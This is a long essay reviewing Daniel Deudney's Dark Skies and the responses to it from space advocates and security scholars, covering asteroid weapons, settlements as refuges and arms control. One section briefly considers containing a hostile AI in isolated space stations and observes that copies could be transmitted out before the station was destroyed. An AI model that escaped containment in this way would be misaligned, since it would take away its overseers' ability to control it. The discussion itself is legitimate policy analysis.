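# Reception and criticism of Daniel Deudney's Dark Skies

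## What Dark Skies argues and what it would stop

In *Dark Skies: Space Expansionism, Planetary Geopolitics, and the Ends of Humanity* (Oxford University Press, 2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling other worlds and militarizing space make human extinction more likely, and that humanity should give up most such projects for at least several centuries. Space advocates usually claim that a species living on several worlds is safer than a species living on one. These advocates responded to the book first, along with security scholars and military reviewers. Philosophers and researchers who study how humanity might end responded later.

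Much of the dispute is about how bad a disaster would be. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, while a catastrophic risk is one of enormous harm from which humanity could still recover. Advocates of space settlement offer it as a remedy for existential risks, but Deudney argues that it should be counted as one.

### From Bounding Power to space

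Deudney, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, came to the subject of space through nuclear weapons. He worked on energy and environment policy in the US Senate in the late 1970s, then at the Worldwatch Institute, a research group in Washington, which published his *Whole Earth Security* in 1983. That short book was already about arms control on a planet linked by missiles and satellites.

Deudney's best-known work, *Bounding Power* (2007), is about what he calls republican security theory. "Republican" refers to the long tradition of thought about republics, not to the American party. According to the theory, people need protection from two opposite dangers, anarchy and despotism. In international relations, anarchy means that no higher authority can settle disputes and enforce the result. Despotism means that so much power is concentrated in one place that nobody can check it.

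In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, an interview he gave while working on *Dark Skies*, Deudney (2016) said he expects either a catastrophic war or some exit from anarchy, because nuclear weapons let states destroy one another so easily. He thinks the two traditional exits are no longer available. No state can conquer the rest, because too many of them can destroy an attacker, and no outside enemy exists to frighten them into uniting. He therefore looks to a third exit, in which states bind one another with increasingly authoritative restraints and gradually stand down their nuclear forces. He is willing to call the result a world government, but it would not be a world state with an army and a capital.

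This hope depends on Earth having no rival powers in space. In a review of *Dark Skies* for *Science & Global Security*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022) identifies the passages that link the two books. Deudney writes that without substantial colonies in space, a world polity would have no outsiders to arm against (p. 308). Once humanity spreads through the solar system, Earth's government becomes one world government among many (p. 353), and it faces the external threat that has so often been a reason to concentrate power.

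### Three programmes under one name

Deudney argues against what he calls space expansionism, the view that a large expansion of human activity into space is desirable and will happen. He divides it into three programmes and names each after its best-known advocates.

The von Braun programme is the military one. Wernher von Braun built rockets for Nazi Germany and later promoted military space projects in the United States, and Deudney thinks his outlook has guided most of what governments have done in space. The Tsiolkovsky programme is named after Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket pioneer who called the Earth humanity's cradle. Its core is space settlement, meaning permanent human communities on other bodies or in large orbiting habitats. Deudney calls this "habitat expansionism", and he also includes in it mining moons and asteroids, building very large structures in space, and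 re-engineering planets and people.

The third programme, named after the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and the astronomer Carl Sagan, uses space technology for the Earth's benefit. It consists of arms control, environmental monitoring, science and protection against asteroids, with states doing most of the work together. Deudney favours something very close to this, so he does not oppose space activity in itself.

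Deudney leaves the theory behind these verdicts to the last of the book's four parts, after long chapters on the space environment and the programmes. A reviewer in The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, found that order confusing. The argument is easier to follow if it starts with missiles.

### Missiles, geography and the solar archipelago

A ballistic missile is a rocket weapon that coasts through space for most of a long flight, and the intercontinental kind carries nuclear warheads. Deudney therefore counts it as a space weapon, a definition that several reviewers dispute. He also calls the missile forces the largest space programme to date, though hardly anyone recognizes them as one. Including them changes the balance of benefits and harms from the Space Age. Weather satellites and satellite navigation remain real benefits, but in a passage that the space ethicist Tony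 Milligan (2024) quotes in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, Deudney concludes that the most consequential effect of space activity so far has been a higher risk of nuclear war (p. 373). A large part of that risk comes from the missiles' speed, which leaves leaders almost no time to decide whether an attack is real.

By Deudney's definition, treaties that limit nuclear missiles also limit space weapons. In the 2016 interview he called these treaties the most successful space programme of all, measured by what they have done for human survival. He also counts missile defences as space programmes, because they need satellites to detect and track incoming warheads, but he thinks they mainly provoke rivals into building new weapons to get past them.

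In the abstract of *Dark Skies*, Deudney describes the region where nearly all space activity has taken place as part of the planet Earth, an outer shell he calls the astrosphere. He considers it smaller, in practical terms, than the atmosphere, and dangerous debris already clutters it. The picture of orbit as an empty frontier is therefore wrong. A state that controlled orbit and stationed weapons there could fire down on any point on Earth.

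Deudney then turns to historical security materialism, his general theory of how geography and technology together shape politics. He holds that material conditions put pressure on politics but leave some choices open. He judges any new territory or machine by whether restraining institutions grow to match the power it brings (p. 292). He adds that geopolitical theory gives no guarantee that people will build these institutions.

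He then applies the test to a settled solar system. Until about five centuries ago, human societies were scattered and largely out of touch, in what he calls an "archipelago Earth". Globalization then connected them. Settlement would undo this on a far larger scale, creating a "solar archipelago" of separate worlds with no authority above them, in which Earth would be one badly placed island among many. Ordinary civilian equipment, above all the machinery for moving asteroids, would have more destructive power than nuclear arsenals do. Deudney expects the system to be "extremely offense dominant" (quoted in Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*), meaning that damaging others would be much easier than defending oneself. Even peaceful worlds would then have reason to fear their neighbours and arm.

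Deudney also doesn't expect freedom inside the settlements. Bowen, a scholar of space warfare who reviewed the book, explains that people on Mars or near Jupiter's moons could not live outside the artificial environment, so whoever controlled it would control them. The engineer Kenneth Roy (2020), reviewing *Dark Skies* for the website Centauri Dreams, finds another reason in the book. Life support and pressure walls are so fragile that one unstable person could kill everyone, so a settlement might have to watch its members very closely to survive.

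Deudney thinks good government is unlikely to prevent all this. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford 2022), a chapter written in response to the book, quotes his argument that if humanity cannot overcome anarchy on Earth, "where so many factors are supportive", it has even less chance among the planets (pp. 368-69). He considers a federation of worlds but dismisses it as impractical (p. 352). He forecasts that the whole enterprise is likely to bring terrible wars and severe tyranny, and in the end to wipe out the human species (p. 265), an outcome he calls "astrocide".

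### The six threats

In chapter 10, the second to last, Deudney divides the forecast into six threats that settlement would create or make worse. The space-settlement advocate Al Globus reports the severity attached to each in *Not so dark skies* (The Space Review, 2020). One threat involves the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that bars nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to celestial bodies.

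| Deudney's label | What he fears | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Malefic geopolitics | Settlers in different environments grow apart, and the conditions of space push their worlds, and in time their species, towards war. | Catastrophic |
| Natural threat amplification | People who can move asteroids can aim one at the Earth, which turns a rare natural hazard into a weapon. | Catastrophic |
| Restraint reversal | Under military pressure from settlements near the Earth, states abandon the Outer Space Treaty, limits on nuclear arms and controls on other dangerous technologies. | Serious |
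| Hierarchy enablement | The Earth comes under a highly centralized world government, which may then turn totalitarian. | Serious |
| Alien generation | Some settlers evolve, or engineer themselves, into new species with little care for the humans on Earth. | Existential |
| Monster multiplication | More societies trying out more technologies and ways of living produce more dangers, including some that nobody can foresee. | Existential |

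The threats reinforce one another, and by Globus's count, deliberate asteroid attacks play an important part in four of the six. Any technology able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, a problem known as the deflection dilemma. Deudney regards the technique as readily achievable and vital for colonizing space, so settlers would have it as a matter of course. According to the abstract of *Dark Skies*, asteroids used as weapons, or "planetoid bombs", have millions of times the destructive potential of all nuclear weapons. Globus and other space advocates dispute that asteroids would make usable weapons.

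In the 2016 interview, Deudney described three routes to hierarchy enablement. First, a state that gained sole military control of orbit would be the de facto ruler of the world. Second, giant engineering projects meant to supply Earth with energy or repair its climate would have the same military reach, even if their builders had only peaceful aims, and he thinks it unrealistic to expect that nobody would exploit it. Third, if settlements on other worlds became armed rivals, the people of Earth would have to unite and ring their planet with weapons.

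Space advocates predict, often with enthusiasm, that humanity will branch into several species as it spreads, perhaps quickly if settlers use genetic engineering. In his argument about alien generation, Deudney accepts this prediction and asks what happens when several intelligent species with very advanced weapons share one solar system. His argument about monster multiplication draws on the political scientist Scott Sagan's research on nuclear accidents, which describes how very complex systems go wrong in ways their operators did not plan for.

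This is also Deudney's reply to the refuge argument, the claim that self-sufficient settlements would let humanity survive a disaster that kills everyone on Earth. He thinks the new dangers of a divided solar system outweigh that protection, while many reviewers think the reverse.

### What he would give up and what he would keep

Deudney sorts his proposals under three verbs: reverse, regulate and relinquish. He defines relinquishment, the most important of the three, as "completely forgoing a technology or activity" (p. 139). His table of candidates for it (p. 372) includes colonies on Mars and on asteroids, as well as large structures in space. His programme goes well beyond restraining Mars colonization, since he also wants states to agree to give up their intercontinental ballistic missiles.

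Deudney is more careful about asteroid deflection. He accepts that a natural impact could be an existential threat and that humanity should be able to prevent one. He would forbid any single state or company from controlling a deflection system (pp. 373-74) and would give the job to a consortium of spacefaring states. The New Atlantis sums up the rule as "do together, never alone". Unlike Carl Sagan, he does not ask for the technology to be held back until a world government exists.

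Deudney would keep many space activities, including communication and weather satellites. He would make more use of satellites to monitor the planet's environment and check that states comply with arms control agreements. He would strengthen the Outer Space Treaty to rule out a wider range of military activity. He would also expand space science, with robotic probes doing most of the exploring and states sharing work on the International Space Station. In a podcast interview that Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space* excerpts, he defended his preference for robots by saying that putting a person into space and keeping them alive costs about what it did fifty years ago, while probes have become cheaper and more capable. He also sees political value in photographs of the whole Earth, which may help people think of themselves as inhabitants of one place.

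In 2016, Deudney justified forbidding things that nobody can yet do by arguing that large-scale space expansion would be very hard to stop once under way. He compared cheaper access to space with cheaper uranium enrichment, an engineering advance that brings something deeply undesirable closer. He said people should be glad that the grand schemes for expansion are not feasible yet.

### For how long

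Deudney judges ambitious space expansion undesirable "for at least several centuries" (p. 381), not forever, although the phrase "completely forgoing" in his definition of relinquishment could suggest a permanent ban. He concedes that "[i]n the very long term, humanity must leave the Earth to survive" (p. 364). Crawford's review cites a personal communication of 28 April 2022 in which Deudney pointed to that concession and indicated that he had not meant the ban to be permanent.

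Deudney also attaches conditions to the delay. In the book's conclusion, quoted by Law & Liberty, he writes that expansion can be better than a dangerous diversion only after humanity has effectively regulated nuclear weapons and stopped wrecking the systems that support life on Earth. "Several centuries" seems to be his guess at the minimum time this will take.

Deudney does not seem to have changed his position since. James Pethokoukis interviewed him in 2021, and the summary in Ricochet's *Daniel Deudney the case against space expansionism* described him as urging people to improve matters on Earth "before we even think about expanding into space". In November 2024, a month after SpaceX first caught a returning rocket, he discussed the perils and promises of expansion with Eleanor Penny for Novara Media's *The New Space Race Is an Arms Race*. The introduction named *Dark Skies* as his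 book and gave no sign that he had changed his mind.

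## Space advocates' replies from 2020: asteroids, refuges and dangerous technologies

In May 2020, the day before SpaceX was due to launch astronauts into orbit, Boston Review published *The Case Against Mars*, an admiring essay on *Dark Skies*. The reviewer accepts nearly all of Deudney's argument and ends by urging that someone take the "space toys" away from billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. The main charge is that advocates of expansion never think through what would happen if they succeeded. They rely on what Deudney calls the ascensionist assumption, the belief that humanity's successors in space will be better than humans, so people on Earth would have no reason to fear them.

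The advocates who replied conceded much of this. Globus, writing in July 2020, called most of the book carefully reasoned. He agreed that his own movement had spent little time on what might go wrong and wanted advocates to remedy that soon. Three months later, Roy told readers of Centauri Dreams that they should appreciate their enemies, who point out things that friends never mention. He thought Deudney had found two problems that advocates still have to solve: how anyone would govern a solar system full of settlements, and how to protect the Earth from one malicious person in control of an asteroid. Dale Skran wrote the most combative reply, *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement* (2024), which the National Space Society published in its journal. Even he grants that advocates usually avoid the subject of government.

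Deudney is an awkward opponent for space advocates because he does not claim that settlement is impossible. Skran's *Astrotopia* (2023), a review of Mary-Jane Rubenstein's book of that name, had already noted that Rubenstein doubts the technology will work, while Deudney argues purely from political science. Showing that the engineering is sound therefore does not refute him, since in his argument better technology would bring the dangers sooner.

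### Asteroids as weapons

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised the deflection dilemma in the 1990s. The dilemma depends on how rare large impacts are. Suppose an asteroid big enough to end civilization hits the Earth once every million years on average. The chance of such an impact in any one century is then 1 in 10,000, and a perfect defence would remove only that risk. If the chance that somebody uses the same equipment to cause an impact is higher than 1 in 10,000 a century, the defence makes the Earth less safe.

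Globus answers that large asteroids will certainly hit the Earth again unless people stop them, so humanity needs the technology to deflect them whether or not it settles space. Deudney also wants a deflection system, but the two disagree about how easily someone who can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could direct one toward it.

Globus says that an asteroid on course for the Earth will miss if it arrives a few minutes early or late, and the arithmetic supports him, at least at first. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across and moves along its orbit at about 30 kilometres a second, so it travels its own diameter in about seven minutes. An asteroid aimed at the planet's centre would therefore have to be roughly four minutes early or late to miss, or somewhat more because the Earth's gravity pulls in near misses. A defender can overshoot that margin by hours or weeks without harm,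 while an attacker has to hit a window of about seven minutes in a year of more than half a million minutes.

Changing an asteroid's speed by two centimetres a second would put it, after ten years, some 6,300 kilometres from where it would have been, which is about the radius of the Earth. (This ignores the curvature of the orbit, which usually enlarges the effect.) That sensitivity makes deflection feasible, but it also makes an asteroid hard to aim as a weapon, because an error of the same size can make it miss. Globus points out that the effect of a push depends on the asteroid's composition, and that sunlight keeps altering its course for years afterwards.

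The argument is good against a single push made decades ahead, but weaker against an attacker who stays with the asteroid and keeps correcting its course. Globus partly admits this when he says that a vigorous mining industry would one day make targeting practical if it routinely moved asteroids. He and Skran doubt that miners would work that way. They expect a factory to travel to the asteroid and send back only refined metal. If they are right, Deudney loses an important premise, that the ordinary equipment of a space economy is also a weapon of mass destruction.

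Globus also thinks others would notice the tampering. Any serious defence programme would track all the large asteroids near the Earth's orbit and predict their paths, so it would detect a change long enough before impact to reverse it. He concedes that a spy inside the tracking organization could hide the new path, and proposes several independent networks so that no single spy could hide it from all of them. An attacker who kept correcting the course would presumably give those networks more chances to detect the change.

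His last argument is that nuclear weapons are better weapons than asteroids. An asteroid threatens only what lies near its path, and a suitable one may not come along for centuries, whereas a warhead is small, easy to hide and precise enough for a limited strike. Both he and Skran cite *Space Weapons, Earth Wars*, a 2002 RAND Corporation report for the US Air Force. According to Skran, its appendix on asteroids concludes that they are not particularly useful as weapons compared with the alternatives.

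That settles what a general would choose, but Roy is worried about someone who, unlike an air force, doesn't want force they can control. A person who hopes to kill everyone has no use for a limited strike and may be willing to wait. Roy wonders whether the answer is a space patrol run like a priesthood, but doesn't decide. He also worries about starships, claiming that a space shuttle moving at a tenth of the speed of light would be a "planet killer". This is an exaggeration, because a craft of about 100 tonnes at that speed would carry the energy of roughly 10,000 megatons of TNT, which is enormous but still thousands of times less than the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

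The Boston Review essay argues that gravity puts the Earth at a military disadvantage. People on Earth must spend a great deal of energy to send anything out of its deep gravity well, while an enemy on the Moon, an asteroid or Mars can drop things on them with little energy. Skran replies that missiles would need months to cross between planets, and asteroids longer, which would give the target time to prepare. He adds that no attacker could destroy thousands of settlements scattered across the solar system all at once and escape retaliation. He also expects the Earth to become so small a part of the solar system's population that nobody would bother to attack it, and asks what motive China has to bomb Luxembourg. This is less reassuring than he seems to intend, since a very weak Earth would be relying on the restraint of others.

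Crawford describes himself, with some caveats, as a space advocate, but he agrees with Deudney on the central comparison. He judges that if nobody can curb anarchy between the planets, a malign actor is almost certainly more likely to aim a large asteroid at the Earth in the next few centuries than a civilization-destroying asteroid is to hit it naturally. This could be true even if an attempt is unlikely, because the natural risk over three centuries is only 3 in 10,000 on the illustrative figure above. Crawford is also comparing a natural impact with an attempted attack, which could fail, so Globus could be right about aiming and detection without refuting him.

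Milligan thinks the danger might be temporary. Aiming an asteroid takes much the same technology as deflecting one, so he imagines a "bottleneck of risk", a dangerous period that humanity has to get through, as it got through the worst of the Cold War. This fits Globus's point that the defender has the easier job, provided the defender sees the asteroid in time. Milligan admits that nobody knows how high the risk would rise or how long the peak would last.

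The reviewer for The New Atlantis objects that Deudney's international consortium could also misuse the technology. Dissidents might hijack the system. The organization might become self-righteous or lose patience with civilian governments, and in a crisis the mere threat of an impact could give it irresistible leverage. The reviewer thinks that most of the safety in Deudney's plan would come from how slowly any international body makes decisions. Other deflection methods raise the same problem. A giant laser built to push asteroids off course could itself be used as a weapon, and *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers* (2024) discusses how to prevent malevolent use if someone hijacks the ground stations or a state or company goes rogue.

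So some organization will probably have this power even if Deudney gets everything he wants. Settlement would give it to more people, which means more possible attackers but also, as Globus says, more people keeping watch. I think the advocates have shown that asteroid bombardment would be slow, difficult and hard to hide, but not that it would stay that way once many independent societies work among the asteroids for centuries, which is the situation Deudney describes.

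### Settlements as refuges

Globus's broadest complaint is that Deudney describes six threats in a future with space settlements but never compares it with a future without them, and never quantifies anything. Globus makes the comparison himself, starting with five dangers that exist whether or not people leave the Earth: a large asteroid, a supervolcano, nuclear war, a pandemic and runaway technology. He argues that any of them could wipe out a species confined to one planet, but that a well-developed society in space could survive and then restock the Earth with people, animals and plants.

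Roy adds gamma-ray bursts, which could destroy the ozone layer with intense radiation from space and little warning. Space settlements would not rely on an ozone layer, and their builders could give them heavy shielding. In *The nutshell kings*, a reply to space sceptics in general, Ćirković (2022) argues that it is hypocritical to worry about interplanetary wars in the distant future when people already own weapons that could ruin their only habitat. He says that threat will remain for as long as humanity has one planet.

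Globus supplies no probabilities either. A simple illustration shows which ones would matter. Let *p* be the chance, over some period, of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth. Let *q* be the chance that settlements outlive that disaster, and *s* the extra risk of human extinction that settlement itself creates. Without settlements, the risk of extinction is *p*. With them it is *p*(1 − *q*) + *s*. Settlement therefore makes extinction less likely only if

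*s* < *p* × *q*

If *p* is 1% and *q* is 50%, settlement must add less than 0.5 percentage points of extinction risk. If *q* is 5%, the limit falls to 0.05 points. These figures are invented, and neither side has supplied real ones, but the inequality shows where the two sides disagree.

The value of *p* is probably lower than Globus's list suggests, because *p* covers only disasters with no survivors. Globus himself notes that pandemics are usually not existential. Milligan accepts that a nuclear war could kill millions but finds the claim that it would wipe out humanity "problematic". Some of these dangers can also be addressed without settling space. *Space Sustainability* (2026) takes much the same position as Deudney. It rejects the idea of a "Planet B", arguing that the idea could make people complacent about ecological damage on Earth, but supports developing the ability to deflect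 an asteroid.

*q* is a bigger problem for the refuge argument, because it stays near zero until settlements can survive without the Earth. Until then, a disaster that kills everyone on Earth would also kill the settlers, only more slowly. Skran writes that the first truly independent settlement is at least several centuries away, and that humanity's chances of survival will improve materially only when a self-sustaining civilization has spread across the inner solar system. Roy expects that settlements will probably need occasional fresh plants, animals and microbes from the Earth, which would delay independence further. Some of the danger could come before the protection, because someone in a colony could be able to move an asteroid before the colony grows all its own food.

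Even when settlements are independent, *q* will depend on the disaster, since a supervolcano would not harm people on Mars but a war might well involve them.

The wait Skran expects is about as long as the delay Deudney asks for, so they partly disagree about when preparations have to begin. Skran replies that nobody knows how long humanity will remain able to go into space. If the opportunity is about to close, he reasons, no effort will be enough, and if it lasts a very long time, slow settlement will do. In his view, hard work now matters only if there is enough time for a determined effort but too little for a leisurely one. Crawford also worries that waiting several centuries could mean missing a brief opportunity.

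This is a reasonable case for starting early, but Skran's table of outcomes shows "species survival" wherever humanity settles space. That amounts to setting *s* at zero, and *s* is the subject of Deudney's book. Skran also stretches the word extinction. He says that many of the disasters people imagine would end only the possibility of space settlement, and one of his examples is a humanity that lives contentedly on Earth for a very long time. Someone not already committed to settlement has no reason to count that as extinction.

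As for *s*, the advocates have mostly concentrated on the wrong threats, wars and asteroid attacks. Deudney rates only alien generation and monster multiplication as existential, and the advocates offer little in reply to these two. Globus says that new species take a long time to evolve, and that genetic engineering and cyborgs could cause trouble on Earth well before large-scale settlement. He largely agrees with Deudney about the unforeseeable dangers, and again relies on the refuge argument, that destroying every settlement would take a much bigger disaster than destroying the Earth.

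The size of *s* also depends on who counts as a survivor, which better estimates of *p* and *q* would not settle. Globus writes that once many settlements are independent, a successful asteroid attack on the Earth would not exterminate humanity. Deudney would say that humanity had been exterminated if the settlers had become a different species by then. In a review of *Dark Skies*, the blogger Peter McCluskey (2023) writes that Deudney sees 10³² aliens in the future, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees 10³² people.

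### AI and other dangerous technologies

Deudney fears that colonies would escape whatever controls people on Earth place on artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. According to Cody Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022), Deudney argues that nobody on Earth could prevent a distant colony from building an AI with goals hostile to people, because the colony would lie outside Earth's direct influence. Fenwick adds that Deudney spends little time on AI and does not ask how its development would affect the course of settlement.

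To make dangerous research safer, Globus and Roy both propose doing it in isolated space stations surrounded by thousands of kilometres of vacuum. Others could destroy a station if something went wrong. Globus thinks even an advanced artificial superintelligence might have difficulty crossing that distance.

This makes sense for some technologies. A germ cannot cross a vacuum unaided, and neither, presumably, could the self-copying machines of the "gray goo" scenario, in which tiny robots turn everything they meet into more of themselves. Skran similarly argues that thousands of separate settlements would be much harder to infect with biological weapons than the Earth, which is one connected biosphere. But separation could also make such weapons more tempting. In a passage that McCluskey quotes, Deudney argues that using a germ able to kill all humans is suicidal as long as everyone is human,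 and that this restraint disappears once the enemy belongs to another species. McCluskey doubts that the possibility is new, since smallpox did something similar in the Americas, and he thinks the outcome depends more on how fast defences develop.

Distance does much less to contain anything that people can send as information. By Globus's figures, Mars is between 54.6 million and 401 million kilometres from Earth, a distance that a radio signal covers in about 3 to 22 minutes. People could send a computer program, a genetic sequence or a weapon design the same way, limited only by the capacity of the link. Deudney remarked in the interview excerpted by Literary Hub that "bandwidth has been the big story" in recent technology. Destroying a station would contain an AI only if no copy had already left. The operators could forbid all transmissions, but then they could not send results home,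 and a laboratory on Earth can also cut its connections.

Crawford argues that the solar system is not too big to govern. Measured by how long a message takes to cross it, he says, it is far smaller today than the thirteen American states were in 1787. That is a fair reply to the claim that distance makes shared government impossible. It helps less with AI, because inspectors and police travel much more slowly than messages. A colony could send a dangerous program to every other settlement within hours, while anyone who wanted to shut the colony down would need months to get there. Globus says, apparently as a point in favour of settlement, that a space-settling civilization could create a dangerous new species much more easily because it could isolate the work in one or a few settlements. An arms controller would worry that this isolation also made the work easier to hide.

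Roy's second argument, which does not depend on distance, is that AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering would be useful in space but are not essential to it, and are so valuable that somebody will develop them on Earth anyway. He thinks only a totalitarian world government could prevent this, though he adds that in this case such a government might be less bad than the dangers it prevented. McCluskey similarly complains that much of what Deudney objects to is only loosely connected to space.

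The timing supports them, because if independent settlements are centuries away, people will have to deal with advanced AI long before any colony can defy the Earth. Fenwick says the whole book may be less relevant to readers who expect advanced AI soon. Skran is hopeful. He says that by the time a colony could defy the Earth, humanity will either have found a way to limit AI or have succumbed to it, and no settler will want to undo limits that keep everyone alive. He proposes that founders of new settlements be required to accept "Solar Accords" banning rogue AI, gray goo and the splitting of humanity into new species. A "Solar Patrol" of Earth people and settlers would enforce the limits on AI, with help from an intelligence network covering the solar system.

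Skran may be right that nearly everyone would want such rules, but Deudney fears the one settlement that would not, and Skran admits that the patrol might fail. His plan also concedes part of the position he set out to defend. A common law for all settlements, backed by a police force and an intelligence service, is an authority above the separate worlds, and Deudney expects a settled solar system to lack one. Skran thinks the rules could start from reasonable ones on Earth and grow along with the settlements.

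## Security scholars and military reviewers, 2020 to 2022: missiles, world government and enforcement

Security scholars routinely study treaties, policing and rival powers, and most of those who reviewed *Dark Skies* were glad that Deudney had brought these subjects into the debate about space. In *An Inflection Point for Space* (2022), the nuclear policy specialist George Perkovich called the book "magisterial" and compared Deudney to Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whose true warnings were ignored. Wendy Whitman Cobb, who teaches strategy at the US Air Force's Air University, called it a "tour de force", though a demanding one. Auriane Mattera, in *La menace de l'espace* (2022), told French readers that a critical assessment of this kind was urgent. Mariel Borowitz reviewed the book for the political science journal *Perspectives on Politics* in September 2021, and Adnan Dal, writing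 in another political science journal that year, described Deudney as a pioneer.

Bleddyn Bowen, then a lecturer in international relations at the University of Leicester, thought *Dark Skies* belonged on any essential reading list about the politics of space. He found its argument "logically sound, but ultimately too pessimistic" about extinction, because he didn't think living in space changes humanity's ability to destroy itself. But he found tyranny in the settlements "all too plausible".

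Major Matthew Sanchez, an officer associated with the US Space Force, wrote the hostile review, which appeared in the Air University journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. He tells readers to come for the clichés of Armageddon and "bring the popcorn". He complains that Deudney never properly defines space expansionists, and wonders whether his own father, who sometimes photographs the Moon through a telescope, is one. The complaint is unfair, because Deudney defines expansionism as a view about what people should do in space, and taking photographs doesn't commit anyone to it. Sanchez also objects that Deudney interviewed no astrophysicists, planetary geologists or military space officials. Astrophysicists could have added little to an argument about rivalry between states. Military officials might have helped, because they know how armed forces use satellites, and Bowen also finds the book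 one-sided on that subject.

### Ballistic missiles as space weapons

In passages that Whitman Cobb quotes, Deudney acknowledges that people have almost always reserved the term "space weapon" for weapons that are based in orbit or attack objects there (p. 156). He also includes ballistic missiles because they depend on space "intrinsically, not incidentally" (p. 157). An intercontinental missile gets its speed and range by coasting above the atmosphere, where almost no air slows it down.

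Bowen replies that an arrow flies through the air and nobody calls it an air weapon. But Deudney's test is whether a weapon depends on space, not just whether it passes through it. Air mostly slows an arrow down, whereas an intercontinental missile could not work without the near-vacuum it crosses. A satellite-guided bomb is a harder case for Deudney because it also depends on space. To exclude it, he would have to call that dependence incidental because the bomb could find its target some other way.

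Whitman Cobb points out that states have never agreed where space begins, so some low-flying missiles might not be space weapons even by Deudney's definition. Intercontinental missiles usually climb to about 1,000 kilometres, far above the commonly proposed boundaries of 80 or 100 kilometres, but a missile with a range of 300 kilometres may climb to only about 75.

She also thinks that much of Deudney's case against space technology depends on this definition. The definition affects how he judges the Space Age, but it matters much less to his case against settlement. Globus says that blaming space settlement for missiles is a little like blaming the car industry for tank warfare. He says the US space programme used military missiles only as its first launchers, and civilian space work has contributed little to missiles since. He adds that commerce now dominates space, since the whole space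 economy was worth $383.5 billion in 2017, when NASA's budget was about $19.6 billion.

Globus is right that giving up Mars would not remove any missiles. Deudney needs separate arguments, about asteroids and rival worlds, to show that settlement is dangerous. Those arguments do not depend on how anyone classifies missiles.

### Space technology and the risk of nuclear war

Whether space technology has made nuclear war more likely is a question of fact, whatever the definition. Bowen and Roy point out that states can deliver nuclear weapons without sending them through space. Propeller aircraft dropped the first ones, and Roy adds hypersonic cruise missiles and Russian torpedoes that can destroy large harbours. Nuclear war therefore does not require ballistic missiles, but Deudney objects to them largely because of their speed. A bomber takes hours to cross an ocean and its crew can turn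 back, while an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour and nobody can recall it. Hypersonic cruise missiles are a better example, but they came decades after ballistic missiles. They matter mainly because a state that gave up ballistic missiles might build them instead.

Bowen also thinks Deudney underestimates the benefits of satellites. They give warning of missile launches and let states check that their rivals are keeping to treaties, which can make a crisis less dangerous. Deudney agrees that satellites help verify treaties, but in the 2016 interview he warned that sensors able to track everything would undermine deterrence, which depends on each side having some weapons that an enemy cannot find and destroy first. He thought only the ocean still hid such weapons, and he saw growing signs that faster computers and cheap underwater drones were making them detectable there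 too. A satellite that counts missiles for a treaty can also help an enemy aim at them, which supports Bowen's view that the technology is neither stabilizing nor destabilizing in itself.

Perkovich calls Deudney "half right" to treat nuclear arms control as the most successful space programme. He agrees that arms control makes rivals more predictable, but thinks Deudney overlooks how far the fear of nuclear retaliation may have reduced conflict between major powers. Nobody knows how many wars deterrence has prevented, or how much missiles have raised the risk of the remaining crises turning nuclear, so nobody can work out the net effect. In 2016 Deudney himself repeated the common observation that the question of how likely deterrence is to fail is "essentially unanswerable". It is hard to see how he can be so sure in *Dark Skies* that a higher risk of nuclear war has been the main result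 of going into space.

Perkovich also reports that a Pentagon official told him the most likely trigger for nuclear war was a conventional war in which the United States and China attacked each other's satellites. This supports Deudney independently of any argument about missiles. It is only one unnamed official's opinion, but the danger is plausible because some satellites that help with conventional fighting also warn of nuclear attack. A country that suddenly loses them may fear that one is coming.

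### Outside threats and tyranny on Earth

Deudney expects armed settlements to push the Earth's government towards tyranny, because it would have to concentrate power to defend the planet. Crawford notes that Alexander Hamilton made much the same argument when defending the proposed American constitution. Hamilton wrote that people who live in constant danger eventually become "willing to run the risk of being less free". His remedy was for the American states to unite so that they would not threaten one another.

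Globus doubts that outside threats have this effect. The Soviet Union, Germany, Italy, China and North Korea became totalitarian, he says, without facing significantly greater threats than Britain, France or Switzerland, which did not. North and South Korea were very similar and faced similar circumstances, but developed opposite political systems. These examples show that a threat alone does not determine whether a country becomes totalitarian, but Deudney claims only that it makes tyranny more likely. South Korea is also an awkward example for Globus, since authoritarian governments ruled it for most of the period until 1987 and used the danger from the North to justify repression.

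Roy fears a world government on the North Korean model that nobody inside could overthrow, and suggests that colonies on Mars or in the asteroid belt might keep it somewhat in check. But if anything, his example supports Deudney, because North Korea has had powerful enemies for more than seventy years and they have not made its government moderate.

Tyranny could also come from orbit, without any settlements. McKenna (2021), in *In Search of Global Security*, compares Deudney with Everett Dolman, whose *Astropolitik* (2002) urged the United States to station weapons in orbit and control who else could enter space. Both think a state that controlled orbit could dominate the Earth, but Dolman expects the United States to use this power benignly, whereas Deudney expects oppression. McKenna leans towards Dolman because the American constitution has checks and balances, but thinks the attempt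 to gain control could bring nuclear powers to the brink of war. He also reports an objection from the political theorists Jonathan Havercroft and Raymond Duvall that most of the world's people would have no say in how the United States used its power.

Bowen rejects the premise, shared by Dolman and Deudney, that command of space brings command of the Earth. In *War in Space* (2020), which Whitman Cobb reviewed together with *Dark Skies*, he compares orbit to a coastline. Weapons on the ground can attack satellites, just as forces on land can attack what passes along a coast. Deudney comes close to agreeing with Bowen when he calls Dolman's proposed missile shield in orbit "starkly utopian" (p. 314). He expects rivals to disrupt the shield or deploy their own. If Deudney is right, a struggle for orbit seems more likely to end in war than in a world empire.

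### Crawford's federation

Crawford would deal with the outside threat by making new colonies part of a federal world government from the day they were founded. This government would handle only what nations cannot handle separately. Citizens would have representatives at each level, and the levels would check one another. In his chapter, Crawford adds that the federation would guarantee colonists rights that local rulers could not easily take away. His model is the United States, where 37 states have joined the original 13 and none has become totalitarian. He would begin by strengthening the United Nations' oversight of space, perhaps with a UN space agency, and he expects world government and space settlement to develop together over the next century or so.

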